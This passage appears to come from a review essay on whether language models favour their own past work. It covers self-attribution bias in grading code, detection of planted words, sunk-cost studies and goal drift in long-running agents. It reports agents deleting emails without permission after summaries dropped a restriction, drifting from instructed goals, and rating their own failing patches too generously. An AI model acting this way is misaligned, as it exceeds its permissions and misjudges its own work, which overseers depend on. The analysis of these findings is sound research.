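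In the third, the message credited the first answer to another model of similar size. The bias disappeared, and Gemma changed the answer in 33.2% of trials when it was shown and 31.3% when it was hidden. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model sticks with an answer only when that answer is its own. However, the new message also warned that the other model's accuracy was unknown, and the original message had no such warning about Gemma's own answer. The warning alone might have led Gemma to disregard the answer it was shown. A message stating that the other model was as accurate as Gemma would have been a better test.

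Gemma also gave contrary advice too much weight. Suppose it is 80% sure of an answer and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. By Bayes' rule, its confidence should fall to

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 0.63

In this example, the rule allows confidence to fall by 17 percentage points. When Gemma's answer was hidden, contradicting advice lowered its confidence on average 2.58 times as much as the rule allows, which here would leave it only about 37% sure. Supportive advice changed its confidence by nearly the right amount. Gemma gave up 85.0% of contradicted answers when they were hidden and 39.2% when they were visible.

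GPT-4o shows how weak this resistance can be. Without advice, it changed 0.7% of its answers when they were visible and 35.2% when they were hidden. When the adviser disagreed, those rates rose to 83.8% and 87.9%. In Bratman's account, an intention should survive some pressure, so a model that keeps its answer only until someone objects isn't committed to it in his sense.

### Grading one's own code

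*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) studies how models rate work that takes more than a moment to produce. Ten models wrote patches, which are small changes to a program, for real problems from the SWE-bench collection and rated how likely the patches were to be correct, from 0 to 10. In the same-turn format, a model wrote and rated a patch in a single reply. In the previous-turn format, the patch was in the model's earlier turn, and the user then asked for a rating. In the baseline format, the user presented the patch in a new conversation. Self-attribution bias is the difference between a patch's rating when the conversation presents it as the model's own and its rating in the baseline.

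SWE-bench includes tests that show whether each patch works, so the researchers could check how well the ratings separated working patches from failing ones. They used the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, counting ties as half. A perfect judge scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5 on average.

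Suppose a judge rates three working patches 9, 8 and 6, and two failing ones 7 and 3. Of the six pairs of a working and a failing patch, only the 6 and the 7 are in the wrong order, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Adding a point to every rating leaves the AUROC unchanged. But if the judge raises only the failing patches, to 8 and 6, two pairs are tied and one is still in the wrong order. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC falls to 4/6, or 0.67.

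GPT-5's AUROC as a judge fell from a baseline of 0.99 to 0.89 in the same-turn format and 0.92 in the previous-turn format. It therefore misordered about 11 and eight pairs in 100, respectively, up from about one. As in the example, this happened because GPT-5 raised its ratings of its own failing patches more than its ratings of its working ones.

The size of this fall is uncertain because Khullar and colleagues describe the 0.99 in two ways. In one passage it is the baseline for a model judging its own patches, and in another it comes from Claude Sonnet 4 judging patches by GPT-5. If the second is right, some of the fall may be due to a change of judge.

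Their comparisons across models don't have this problem. Each model rated patches by every model in both the baseline and the previous-turn format, and the researchers calculated how much the previous-turn format raised its ratings. The increase was largest for the model's own patches and often disappeared for other models' patches. If the format only made models more generous, it should have raised the ratings of every model's patches.

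Telling a model that it had written a patch did not have the same effect. When the user presented a patch, average ratings typically stayed within half a point whether the user described it as the model's own work, described it as another model's work, or named no author. The models rated how risky the code was, so the results are only indirect evidence about ratings of correctness.

A label may be able to cancel an impression of authorship that the conversation has created, but not create one. This would reconcile Khullar's results with Kumaran's third experiment, in which naming another author removed the bias. In Kumaran's experiment, the answer was apparently still in the model's own turn, where the model would normally treat it as its own, whereas Khullar's labels were attached to code in the user's turn.

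### Why authorship matters for a grade

In the essay studies, the model's ratings of Putin moved toward the essay's view even when the user had supplied the essay. The difference probably comes from what the model was judging.

| Experiment | What the model judged | What varied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cummins and colleagues | Putin | Whether the model or the user supplied the essay | Ratings moved toward the essay either way |
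| Kumaran and colleagues | An answer about a city | Whether the message credited it to the model or to another one | The model stuck with a visible answer only if it was credited with it |
| Khullar and colleagues | A patch | Whether it appeared in the model's turn or the user's | Higher ratings in the model's turn, mainly for its own patches |
| Khullar and colleagues | A patch in the user's turn | Which author the user named | Little difference |

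An essay praising Putin contains claims that can shift the model's rating of him, whoever wrote the essay. A patch ordinarily contains no claims about its own quality, and its content is the same in both formats. Any effect of the content therefore cancels out in the comparison, which leaves the apparent author as a possible cause of any difference in ratings.

People could easily show the same combination. A colleague's persuasive chapter might change the civil servant's mind about flood barriers as much as her own would, but she might still grade her own more gently.

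These results come from different models and tasks. A better experiment would measure both outcomes together, by placing the same essay in either turn and asking the model to rate Putin and the essay.

If the coding results carry over to the flood report, the agent's opinion of chapter five may depend on when someone asks for it. Just after the agent drafts the chapter, the text is in its own turn. The next morning, the agent reads the chapter from a file and may judge it more strictly. This is a guess, because Khullar and colleagues didn't test long sessions or conversations that the model had summarized.

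### Disowning planted words

Models are less lenient toward someone else's code placed in their own turn than toward code they wrote, which suggests that they can sometimes distinguish the two. How they could do this is not obvious. A model computes its internal states in the same way whether it wrote the preceding words or an experimenter inserted them, so it has no separate record of having written them. It could still compare the words with what it had been about to write.

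Experiments at Anthropic support this. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) showed Claude models a sentence and asked what word came to mind. He then prefilled an unrelated word, such as "bread", as their answer and asked whether they had meant to say it. The models usually said it was an accident.

Lindsey repeated this while adding a pattern associated with the planted word to the model's internal activity. To find the pattern, Lindsey recorded the model's activity when someone asked about that word and subtracted its average activity for other words. The model was more likely to say that it had meant the word if Lindsey added the pattern while it was reading the sentence, before the planted word. Adding the pattern afterwards had no similar effect. The models seem to check a word against an earlier internal state, at least some of the time. The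 effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models tested.

When the model accepted a planted word, it also made up a reason for it, much like the people who defended a photograph they hadn't chosen. Switching the photograph was enough to fool those people, but the model usually rejected the word until Lindsey also changed its internal state.

G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found a similar check in Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. They asked the model to think of a food and prefilled the start of its answer with text about haggis, which it correctly reported as planted. They then replaced the internal states it had stored for the question with those for a request to describe haggis. Across five topics, the probability that the model called the text planted was between 0.56 and 0.99 before the replacement. Afterward, it was below 0.01 for four topics and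 0.16 for the fifth. The reverse procedure could make the model say that answers it had freely given were not its own.

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tried longer and less obvious insertions. They first found simple preferences that a model expressed consistently across seven rewordings, such as independent video games over blockbusters. They then inserted text arguing for the opposite choice and asked the model whether any of its earlier text had been inserted. Claude Opus 4.5 identified between 9% and 35% of these insertions, depending on where they appeared, and never said that its own text had been inserted. More detailed prompting raised the detection rate considerably. In a separate test, models asked only to continue an altered conversation almost never mentioned the alteration.

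Models sometimes rejected an opinion attributed to them without noticing that someone else had written it. When the planted text was a complete earlier turn, Claude Opus 4.5 did this in 28% of cases, returning to its usual preference without identifying the insertion. Writing style mostly affected whether a model disowned the text, while the opinion in it mostly affected whether the model returned to its usual preference.

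Gemini and GPT-5.2 were also more likely to claim authorship of successful coding sessions than failed ones. Claude Opus 4.6 disowned nearly all the sessions, including most of its own successful ones. If models claim work because it is good, claimed authorship will correlate with high ratings even when authorship does not raise the rating. Khullar and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing where each patch would appear.

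### Choosing one's own work over a rival's

The experiments with answers and patches keep the work the same and change its apparent author. In an older kind of study, a model compares different outputs, one of which is its own. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found that GPT-4 could recognize its own text to some extent, and that models' recognition of their own text was correlated with their preference for it. Lindsey notes that a team led by Davidson used different prompts and found no consistent self-recognition, because models picked the answer they considered best.

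A model may prefer its own text for reasons other than having written it. The text may be better. Or the model may rate a certain style highly and therefore write in it, in which case it would prefer text in that style whoever wrote it.

The second explanation comes from *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025), which avoided the problem by testing only names, with no work to judge. Models wrote one of two model names after each word in a list that mixed good words such as "love" with bad ones such as "hate". On the ChatGPT website, GPT-4o favored "GPT" over "Claude" in 90% of its pairings. Through the programming interface, where no instruction identified the model, it did so in 51%.

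When Lehr and colleagues then told GPT-4o that it was ChatGPT, it favored "GPT" in 91% of pairings, compared with 0.4% when they told it that it was Claude, in which case it almost always favored Claude. Merely mentioning the name didn't explain this, because GPT-4o didn't show its usual preference for "GPT" when told "You are not ChatGPT".

A single sentence was therefore enough to reverse GPT-4o's preference, although it had done nothing under Claude's name, so past labor did not produce the preference. A stated author made little difference to ratings of code, but a model rating a patch can judge the code itself, while a model comparing two names has little else to judge.

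Whether a model is right to prefer its own work depends on the alternative. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) describe how the research group Epoch AI tested models on tasks from its own work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models in a later round met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. A model that preferred its own work on such a task to a good employee's would therefore probably be wrong, at least by Epoch's standards.

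### Blind spots, familiarity and consistency

A model could prefer its own work to something better because it has the same blind spots when judging as when writing, even if its judgment doesn't depend on who wrote the work. A model that can't identify what makes a research plan good will write a poor one and then fail to see what is wrong with it. Similarly, a model that doesn't account for empty lists will write code that crashes on one, and may miss the same bug when reviewing the code.

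However, blind spots can't explain self-attribution bias, because a model that can't detect a bug should also miss it when the user presents the patch. Khullar and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Tsui and colleagues in which models corrected errors from outside sources but missed identical errors in their own output, so they evidently knew how to fix them.

Familiarity could also explain why a model prefers its own answer to a rival's. A model's own writing consists of words it finds likely, and Wataoka and colleagues found in 2024 that models acting as judges favor text they find likely, whoever wrote it. Familiarity seems a poor explanation for self-attribution bias at first, because the words of a patch are the same in both turns.

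But how certain a model is of the next word in a text can depend on where the text appears. G. and Lindsey measured this with entropy, which is lower when a model is more certain. Each of five models had lower entropy when reading its own text than when reading any other model's. For Llama 3.1 70B, the gap was largest when the text was in the assistant's turn. The version of Llama that had not been trained to be an assistant showed no such gap.

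That matches the pattern in Khullar's study, where models were most lenient toward their own code when it appeared in their own turn. But it doesn't show that certainty about the next word leads to a high opinion of the code. G. and Lindsey didn't ask models to rate anything, and they tested older models on simple questions, which is quite different from GPT-5 reviewing a patch.

The third explanation is consistency. In most conversations, people don't call a solution worthless right after offering it. A model that has learned this pattern would tend to rate its own patch favorably after writing it, or to repeat its own earlier answer. This explains why leniency depends on whose turn the patch appears in, and why the effect was at least as strong when the model wrote and rated the patch in one reply. Kumaran and colleagues also favor an explanation based on self-consistency. But consistency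 alone doesn't explain why another model's patch in the same position gets less leniency, unless the model also detects that the patch doesn't read like its own.

Consistency and some recognition of the model's own text seem to best explain the coding results, but familiarity would produce much the same ratings. One way to separate these explanations would be to rewrite a model's patch so that it works identically but uses unfamiliar wording and layout, then put it back in the model's turn. The rating should fall if familiarity causes the leniency and stay about the same if consistency does, provided the new style doesn't stop the model from recognizing the patch as its own.

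Neither explanation requires the model to be attached to its work. Attachment might be detectable if the model had to give up something it would otherwise choose in order to keep the patch, but none of these experiments included that choice.

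## Whether language models value what cost more work

Models grade their own code more gently than the same code from a user, but the work of writing it may not be the cause, since the coding experiments did not vary how much work a patch had taken. The civil servant might be just as gentle with a report she wrote quickly in an afternoon. To show that labor raises the value placed on a product, an experiment has to vary the labor and keep the product the same.

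For a language model, more work means producing more text in the form of extra drafts, tool calls and reasoning. Most of the relevant experiments have varied something close to labor, such as who made an earlier decision, how much money someone had spent, or how many steps an agent had apparently taken.

### Staw's investment task with o4-mini

Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, gave Staw's task to o4-mini, a small OpenAI model. The model made the first investment itself in half of the 2,000 trials, and a predecessor had made it in the other half. The model then divided the second sum, $20 million, between the two divisions.

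| Average given to the earlier choice, in millions | It had done well | It had done badly |
|---|---|---|
| The model had chosen it | $14.41 | $4.65 |
| A predecessor had chosen it | $14.19 | $5.18 |

The students in Staw's study gave a failing division more money if they had picked it themselves. The model gave slightly less to a division it had picked, which is the reverse of escalation. The difference was only $0.53 million, less than 3% of the budget, but it looks larger as an effect size (d = −0.54) because the model's answers varied so little.

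Responsibility may not have caused even this small reversal. When the model had made the first choice, the prompt added that senior management was watching its performance closely and that its job depended on sound judgment. This could have made the model more cautious about a failing division. The model also picked its own division, while the researchers picked the predecessor's at random, so the two conditions may contain different mixtures of divisions. Finally, o4-mini's training data probably included descriptions of Staw's study, and the prompts kept the original dates of 1967 and 1972, so the model may have recognized a famous mistake and avoided it.

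In another 2,000 trials, the model advised a vice president who had made the first investment alone. After bad results, it never supported investing more in the same division. After good results, it supported staying with the successful division in 5.6% of trials and leaving it in 85.8%. Barkett and colleagues interpret these answers as cost-benefit reasoning, but it is strange for such reasoning to favor leaving a successful division so often.

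### Deliberation between two models

Barkett and colleagues then had two copies of the model exchange three rounds of messages before deciding. In every trial, the decision followed bad results. The copies escalated in 46.2% of 249 trials when one was a vice president and the other only an adviser, and in 99.2% of 251 trials when they were peers deciding together.

That is a striking difference, but the published figures contain an error. The paper lists the average share of the money that went to one of the divisions, Consumer Products, as 0.462 with an adviser and 0.992 with peers. The overall average should then be

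(249 × 0.462 + 251 × 0.992) / 500 ≈ 0.73

The paper gives it as 0.487. The two shares are identical to the escalation rates, probably because someone copied them into the wrong column, so it is unclear how much money each kind of pair gave to the failing division.

A bigger problem with the design is that no pair inherited its first decision from someone else. Peers may have agreed to support the failing division because they had chosen it, or because one of them argued that it needed the money and the other went along. A comparison with pairs that inherited the decision would help separate these explanations.

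### A career tied to the failing division

In the last study, the model played a vice president of finance who had championed one division for more than twenty years. That division was declining while another was growing. His stock options depended on the declining division, his job and reputation were at risk, and he was going through a divorce and had a child's college tuition to pay. Across 2,000 trials, the model gave the declining division an average of 68.95% of a $50 million budget.

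This result may reflect role-play rather than attachment. The model had not chosen the division or done any work for it, and the twenty years existed only in the prompt. A novelist writing the same scene might also have the man put $34 million into his old division without being attached to it. The prompt also asked the model to weigh the decision as a leader facing sunk costs and concerned about his legacy, which nearly describes the expected behavior.

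Even within the story, the decision isn't clearly a sunk-cost error. A man whose stock options depend on a division has a selfish reason to fund it, whatever he has invested in the past. Barkett and colleagues compared the average with an even split, not with the model's answers to a plainer prompt, so we can't tell from the study which part of the story affected the model's answers. A useful control would keep the twenty years of work but tie the stock options to the growing division.

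Many of the answers were also identical. The published quartiles imply that at least a quarter of all answers were exactly 64.61% and about another quarter were 83.60%. The 2,000 trials are therefore mostly repetitions of a few responses to one prompt.

Role-play is the simpler explanation, and it still matters in practice because a company that gives an agent an elaborate professional identity may get the decisions such a person would make. Those decisions are not evidence that the model valued the division.

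### Money already spent

Bose tested for sunk-cost effects more directly, by adding or removing a sentence about an earlier investment. The model, gpt-oss-120B, decided whether to continue a project, with 160 trials in each of twelve conditions. The conditions varied whether the experiment was named, whether the scenario was a textbook one or invented, and whether the model was given an agreeable personality, a disagreeable one or none.

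In nine conditions, the sentence did not change how often the model continued. In the other three, it changed the rate by 0.6, −1.3 and −1.9 percentage points, or one to three answers. The benchmark's figure for people is about 35 points.

This result is consistent, but it covers only one model and one scenario of each kind. The scenarios also stated that continuing had poor prospects and that stopping would be more cost-effective. If that is why the model almost never continued, an earlier investment was unlikely to change its choice. People sometimes continue even hopeless projects, as Arkes and Blumer's students did with the outdated plane, so the model probably does differ from people. A better test for a small effect would use projects that the model continues about half the time.

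Studies of other models suggest that the effect is generally weak in short scenarios like these. Bose cites a 2026 study by Pagliaro that measured eleven biases in eight models and found weak to negligible sunk-cost effects in all of them. Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues scored biases from −1 to 1 in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024). GPT-4o scored 0.12 for escalation of commitment, compared with 0.60 for anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen.

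### Searches that lead nowhere

Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, came closer to testing the effect of labor than a sentence about money does. They varied how much fruitless work a model appeared to have done, using small collections of documents they wrote about fictional people and organizations. In one collection, the model had to find out which organization an event's curator had founded. One chain of four documents led to the answer, and another, starting from the event's organizing committee, led nowhere.

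Xiao and Yu prefilled the model's history with zero, two, five or ten searches along the useless chain. The model then had twelve tool calls of its own. They counted a switch if at least one of its searches returned mostly documents from the useful chain. To control for longer context, they gave the model ten searches of about the same total length that had returned only irrelevant documents.

With no history, every model switched every time. The table shows six of the nine models that completed this comparison. The last column comes from a separate test, in which the researchers described the same ten steps as either the model's own work or a previous assistant's.

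| Model | Switched after irrelevant searches | Switched after dead-end searches | Change in switching if the work was someone else's (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 85.0% | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 92.0% | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 95.0% | 0.0 |
| GLM-5 | 100% | 82.6% | −3.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | 87.0% | 23.5% | −8.0 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 100% | 100% | −0.5 |

Eight of the nine models switched less often after the dead-end searches than after the irrelevant ones, so context length alone doesn't explain the effect. The content of the searches might, because the dead-end searches contain names and leads that the model can pursue and the irrelevant ones don't. The final message also told the model to continue from where it had left off. A sensible new employee with the same notes might pursue the same leads for a while, regardless of how long anyone had spent on them.

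The models were about as likely to stay on a dead end when the work was supposedly someone else's, which supports this reading. Qwen3-Next even leaned towards staying longer with another assistant's work, though the difference could be due to chance. However, the researchers summarized these steps before the question instead of presenting them as the model's own earlier turns. Labels on code in a user's message also had little effect on ratings, while putting the code in the model's turn did affect them. There is still no comparison between the full search history in the model's own turns and the same history from another agent.

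Xiao and Yu also ran a version in which the models did the fruitless work themselves, because the search tool steered their first five searches towards the dead end. Claude Opus 5 nearly always went on to search freely, and it then switched in 85.4% of those runs. This version had no comparison group whose first five searches had been harmless, so it's unclear whether the model's own labor made it less likely to switch.

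### Half-filled fishing nets

*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which players can see their past work and lose it if they switch goals. In each of 300 rounds, the player adds crabs, octopuses or fish to a net. A full net earns a point, but changing to another animal empties the net. The amounts on offer change over time, so abandoning a half-full net is sometimes the better choice.

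The researchers calculated how much better the alternative had to be before a player was equally likely to stay or switch. A player who judged this perfectly would score 0, and one who stayed too long would score above 0. People averaged 3.17, Gemini 2.5 Pro 2.49 and GPT-5 4.55. Claude Sonnet 4.5 abandoned its initial choice once in each of 10 runs and never in the other 30, so the researchers could not calculate a score for it.

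These models therefore sometimes persist too long, and two of them did so more than people. The calculation already accounts for a half-full net needing less filling, so the smaller amount of remaining work doesn't explain the excess. The excess may still have little to do with valuing the work already done. In the same paper's main experiment, on brewing potions, most models settled on one potion and kept choosing it, and a habit of repeating the last choice would also produce excess persistence in the fishing game. One could test this by starting some games with a net that another player had half filled. If the model abandoned that net sooner than an equally full one of its own, either repetition or past effort could be responsible, but if it kept filling both for equally long, neither would be a good explanation.

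### Preferred outcomes and better work

Caring about something could affect effort as well as persistence. People often work harder for a cause they care about, and Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models do the same. The study looked for an effect of preference on effort, which is the reverse of effort justification, but it helps show how much weight a model's stated preferences deserve as evidence.

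Seven models first made many choices between pairs of outcomes, such as saving people of one nationality or another. The choices were consistent enough that a ranking fitted to some of them predicted an average of 94.4% of the others. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and translated Chinese texts. According to the prompt, if a model's work won a competition, a sponsor would fund an outcome that was either high or low in that model's ranking. Three other models judged each pair of texts without being shown which outcome the writer had been promised.

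| Comparison | How often the named version won | Clear effects, out of 28 combinations of model and task |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome, against a dispreferred one | 51.2% | 0 |
| Direct instruction to do excellent work, against none | 76.8% | 25 |
| "World-class" writer, against a "skilled" one | 61.2% | 10 |

The results with the direct instruction show that the models could do better and that the judges could recognize the improvement. Some of the improvement came from length, because the instruction produced longer texts and the judges tended to prefer those, but the essays also had deeper arguments and the translations were more fluent.

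Zhou and Ackerman checked several other explanations for why preferred outcomes didn't improve the models' work. Larger gaps in preference didn't produce larger gaps in quality, and letting the models reason before writing essays didn't help. The models did take some account of what their work would fund. When winning would support a harmful cause, their texts beat those written with no cause at stake only 40.5% of the time.

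The study doesn't show that the models' preferences are empty. A preference need not affect the quality of work, since a good translator is equally careful for every client, and the models may also have doubted that any sponsor existed. Zhou and Ackerman cite work by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and what they refused to do, while the effects on task performance were mixed or absent. A model's stated preferences may predict its next choice better than they predict its effort.

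Statements about motivation have a similar weakness. In *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026), Mistral 7B, a small model, rated its motivation before a task. A prompt meant to induce guilt raised that rating from 81 to 90 but didn't significantly change the model's performance or the length of its answers.

### The missing experiment

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an IKEA-effect or effort-justification experiment on a language model in which the amount of work varies and the finished product stays the same, though such an experiment would not be hard to run.

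One test would have a model write a short report and revise it twenty times. The researcher would then show the model the final text in four versions of the conversation, presenting it as the product of either one pass or twenty revisions, by either the model or another author. In each version, the model would rate the report and then decide whether to replace it with a rival. Blind judges would have scored all the reports beforehand, so the researcher could measure how much better a rival had to be for the model to replace the original half the time.

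Suppose, with invented numbers, that the rival has to be better by this many points:

| | One pass | Twenty revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own report | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Another author's report | 0.5 | 1.1 |

The part of the effect that depends on the labor being the model's own is

(1.5 − 0.6) − (1.1 − 0.5) = 0.3

The other 0.6 points come from the record of twenty revisions, regardless of who made them. These points could reflect a reasonable guess that a much-revised report is good, just as a reader might trust a textbook in its ninth edition.

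Longer context is the main confound. Twenty revisions fill the conversation with earlier drafts that repeat the report's arguments, include the reasons for each change, and make the final wording more familiar. Comparing the two authors removes much of this confound, but the drafts could still affect the model differently when they appear in its own turns. One control would present the same drafts as twenty separate attempts by different writers, so that the model would read the same words without any history of revision. Another would match the length with revisions of an unrelated report, as Xiao and Yu did with irrelevant searches.

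The experiment should also vary how the work ends. Norton and colleagues found that, in people, the extra value largely disappeared when builders took their product apart or had to stop early. The twenty revisions could end with an editor accepting the report in some conversations and rejecting the identical text in others. If only accepted work gained value, the result would fit the competence account, but the model might only be treating the verdict as evidence of quality. To check, the researcher could have the same editor accept or reject a report written in one pass and see whether the verdict made as much difference.

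## Agents that read their own action histories

In most of the model experiments so far, a model read a piece of work and answered a question about it. An agent on a long job decides what to do next hundreds of times, and it reads a record of its earlier steps before each decision. The agent with the flood report may start chapter six because the manager asked for a report, or because chapter six is the obvious next entry in a month of logged drafts. To distinguish these two reasons, researchers have given agents one goal and a history that serves a different goal, then observed whether the agents follow the goal or the history.

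### What an agent finds when it resumes

The AI Village is a long-running project in which several agents pursue goals that its organizers set. According to Asterisk's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, a Village agent starts each session by reading who it is, what tools it has, its current goal, recent chat messages, its memory file and a little of its session history. After 40 actions it decides what to add to the memory file. AI Digest's *How the AI Village works* adds that the agent rewrites the file when it gets too long, and keeps it when the organizers set a new goal. An agent can therefore begin a new assignment with months of notes about old ones.

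Developers present such notes to the agent in different ways. *RECAP* (2026) prompts the model to write a handoff summary "for another agent" and keeps the original task next to it. *FOCUS* (2026) describes the reader of the notes as the model's future self, which "will trust them as its own record", and returns the notes in the agent's own turn. Giving an agent the same notes in both ways would be an easy test of whether apparent authorship affects how closely it follows them.

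Some programs replace the whole conversation with the summary, including the message that assigned the task. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, had agents rebuild existing software from scratch under three rules against cheating. On average, about one of the three rules was missing from the first summary and about two from the tenth. The losses add up because each summary draws on the one before and can only discard more, as *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out. Models varied widely, with Claude Opus 4.6 leaving out an average of 0.51 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex leaving out 2.73.

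Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions. Summaries lost about 6% of the users' instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. The researchers suggest that a model writing a summary keeps the information it needs to continue the task, but may omit some that it needs to do the task correctly.

They did not count how often a summary loses the fact that somebody assigned the task. That fact seems to be at similar risk, because an agent can carry on without it. "The manager wants a neutral report on flood defenses by March" could easily become "Flood report: chapters 1 to 5 drafted, chapter 6 next." In the next session, the agent would see a project under way but not whose idea it was.

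Such a loss can change what an agent does. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion and told it not to act until the user said so. Before the program summarized the conversation, the agent deleted nothing in 100 sessions. Afterwards, it deleted emails without permission in 30 of 100 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had left out the restriction. One summary had also changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional and spam emails. When the user repeated the restriction, the number of sessions with unauthorized deletions fell to 13. The missing restriction explains much of the change in behavior but not all of it, and the changed task may explain some of the rest.

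### How a log can outweigh an instruction

Bayes' rule, used earlier to express Bem's theory, can also show what a reader could reasonably conclude from a log. The numbers here are invented for illustration.

Suppose the manager asked for a neutral comparison of flood defenses. When the agent resumes, it gives a probability of 0.95 that this is still the goal, since the manager may have changed the assignment in a message that is no longer in the context. The rival possibility is that the report should make the case for flood barriers. Each logged action, such as looking up the price of steel gates, is 1.5 times as likely under the rival goal. After n actions, the odds in favor of the instructed goal are

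odds = (0.95 / 0.05) / 1.5ⁿ = 19 / 1.5ⁿ

| Logged actions | Probability of the instructed goal |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 0.79 |
| 8 | 0.43 |
| 10 | 0.25 |

Each action is weak evidence, but eight of them are enough to make the rival goal the more likely one. If the log also records that the manager ordered each of these actions, the probability stays at 0.95, because the agent would have been equally likely to take them under either goal. A summary that keeps all ten actions but omits the orders would lower the probability to 0.25.

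The calculation treats every action as separate evidence, which is often wrong. If the agent made one decision about barriers on the first day and the other nine steps followed from it, the ten actions together provide little more evidence than one, and the probability should be about 0.93. An agent that copies its own earlier steps and then counts each copy as new evidence would come to believe in the rival goal on too little evidence.

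### The first measurements of goal drift

In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) were the first to measure goal drift over long contexts. They used a simulated investment fund in which an agent bought and sold stocks each quarter, with instructions either to maximize profit or to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies it owned. The fast-growing stocks all belonged to heavy emitters, so the agent couldn't do both. In some runs, it received news stories and emails that contained arguments for the other goal but no instruction to adopt it.

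The main drift score compares how much of its available money an agent invested in line with its goal in a test run and in an undisturbed baseline run:

drift = share in the baseline run − share in the test run

If the shares are 80% and 60%, the drift is 0.2. A negative drift counts as zero. A second score measures how much of the portfolio remained in stocks the agent should have sold.

All four models, which date from 2024, drifted under outside pressure when their instructions simply stated the goal. Scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. Telling the agent that the stated goal was its only one reduced the drift substantially.

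The runs with a temporary goal bear more directly on past work. The agent first had to maximize profit until the fund reached $5 billion, and then minimize emissions and sell the fund's worst emitters. The longer the profit phase lasted, the more the agents drifted afterwards. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a profit phase of 16 quarters, even without outside pressure. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, though it was slow to sell a few after the longest profit phases. Agents generally drifted more by failing to sell old stocks than by buying new ones of the wrong kind.

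At the end of each run, Arike and colleagues asked the agent what goal it was generally following. The answers mostly matched what the agents had done. Claude 3.5 Sonnet always named the right goal. GPT-4o mini named a wrong or mixed goal in a large majority of the runs that combined a temporary goal with outside pressure. Without the pressure, agents that had drifted nearly always described a mixture of the two goals.

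Forgetting the instructions doesn't explain all of these answers. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku recounted both phases correctly, described how criticism had led the fund to abandon its environmental limits, and concluded that it was now in "pure performance maximization mode". This reads as if the agent inferred its goal from its own history. But it was answering a question after the fact, so it may only have been describing conduct that had some other cause.

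### Why the agents drifted

Arike and colleagues ran several tests to find what causes the drift. They first replaced the temporary phase with a filler message of the same length. Drift was usually much lower, so distance from the original instructions isn't the main cause.

The researchers then kept the messages that the agent had received in the temporary phase but replaced each of the agent's actions with a sentence of random characters. The more of these sentences the history contained, the worse the agents did at returning to their task. The sentences contained no information about what the fund wants or what the agent values, so copying is the natural explanation. The models most prone to drift also tended to do worst in this test, but most of those correlations were not statistically significant, and the researchers call the result only suggestive. The test also shows that agents can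 copy nonsense, which doesn't establish that they pick up goals by copying.

In another test, the agents kept their portfolios and instructions but lost their histories. Drift nearly disappeared, and the length of the profit phase no longer mattered. Holding the stocks was not enough to make the agents favor them. The test included no outside pressure, so it doesn't show whether agents without a history would also resist such pressure.

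### Newer models and borrowed records

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the trading task with models from 2025. The newer models showed essentially no drift over 30 quarters of outside pressure.

The researchers then had each model take over a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted away from profit over 30 quarters. The earlier steps appeared in the conversation as if the new model had taken them, much like the forged log of work on the flood report. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had kept to their goal when working from their own records, usually continued the drift. Models that reason in writing before they answer resisted better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the instructed goal. Every model took over the same run, so a different record might have been easier or harder to resist.

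In a similar simulation of an emergency room, nearly every model recovered after taking over. Menon and colleagues suggest that the right action is clearer in sorting a queue of patients than in managing a portfolio.

They also tested whether a model is more attached to a record it produced itself. After a model had pursued profit for 15 quarters, the researchers rewrote its original instructions to say that the goal was low emissions, without announcing the change. They counted a model as having switched if nearly all its investments over the next ten quarters matched the new goal.

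| Model | Without written reasoning | With written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 models | | Reliably switched |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Reliably switched | Reliably switched |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Consistently kept pursuing profit | Usually switched |
| Qwen3-235B | Consistently kept pursuing profit | |

If doing the work made a model stick to it, the model should have had more trouble departing from its own record than from GPT-4o mini's. Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning had less trouble. But the two records served different goals and differed in other ways too. For a fair comparison, Menon and colleagues would have needed to run the same reversal on another model's record of 15 profitable quarters.

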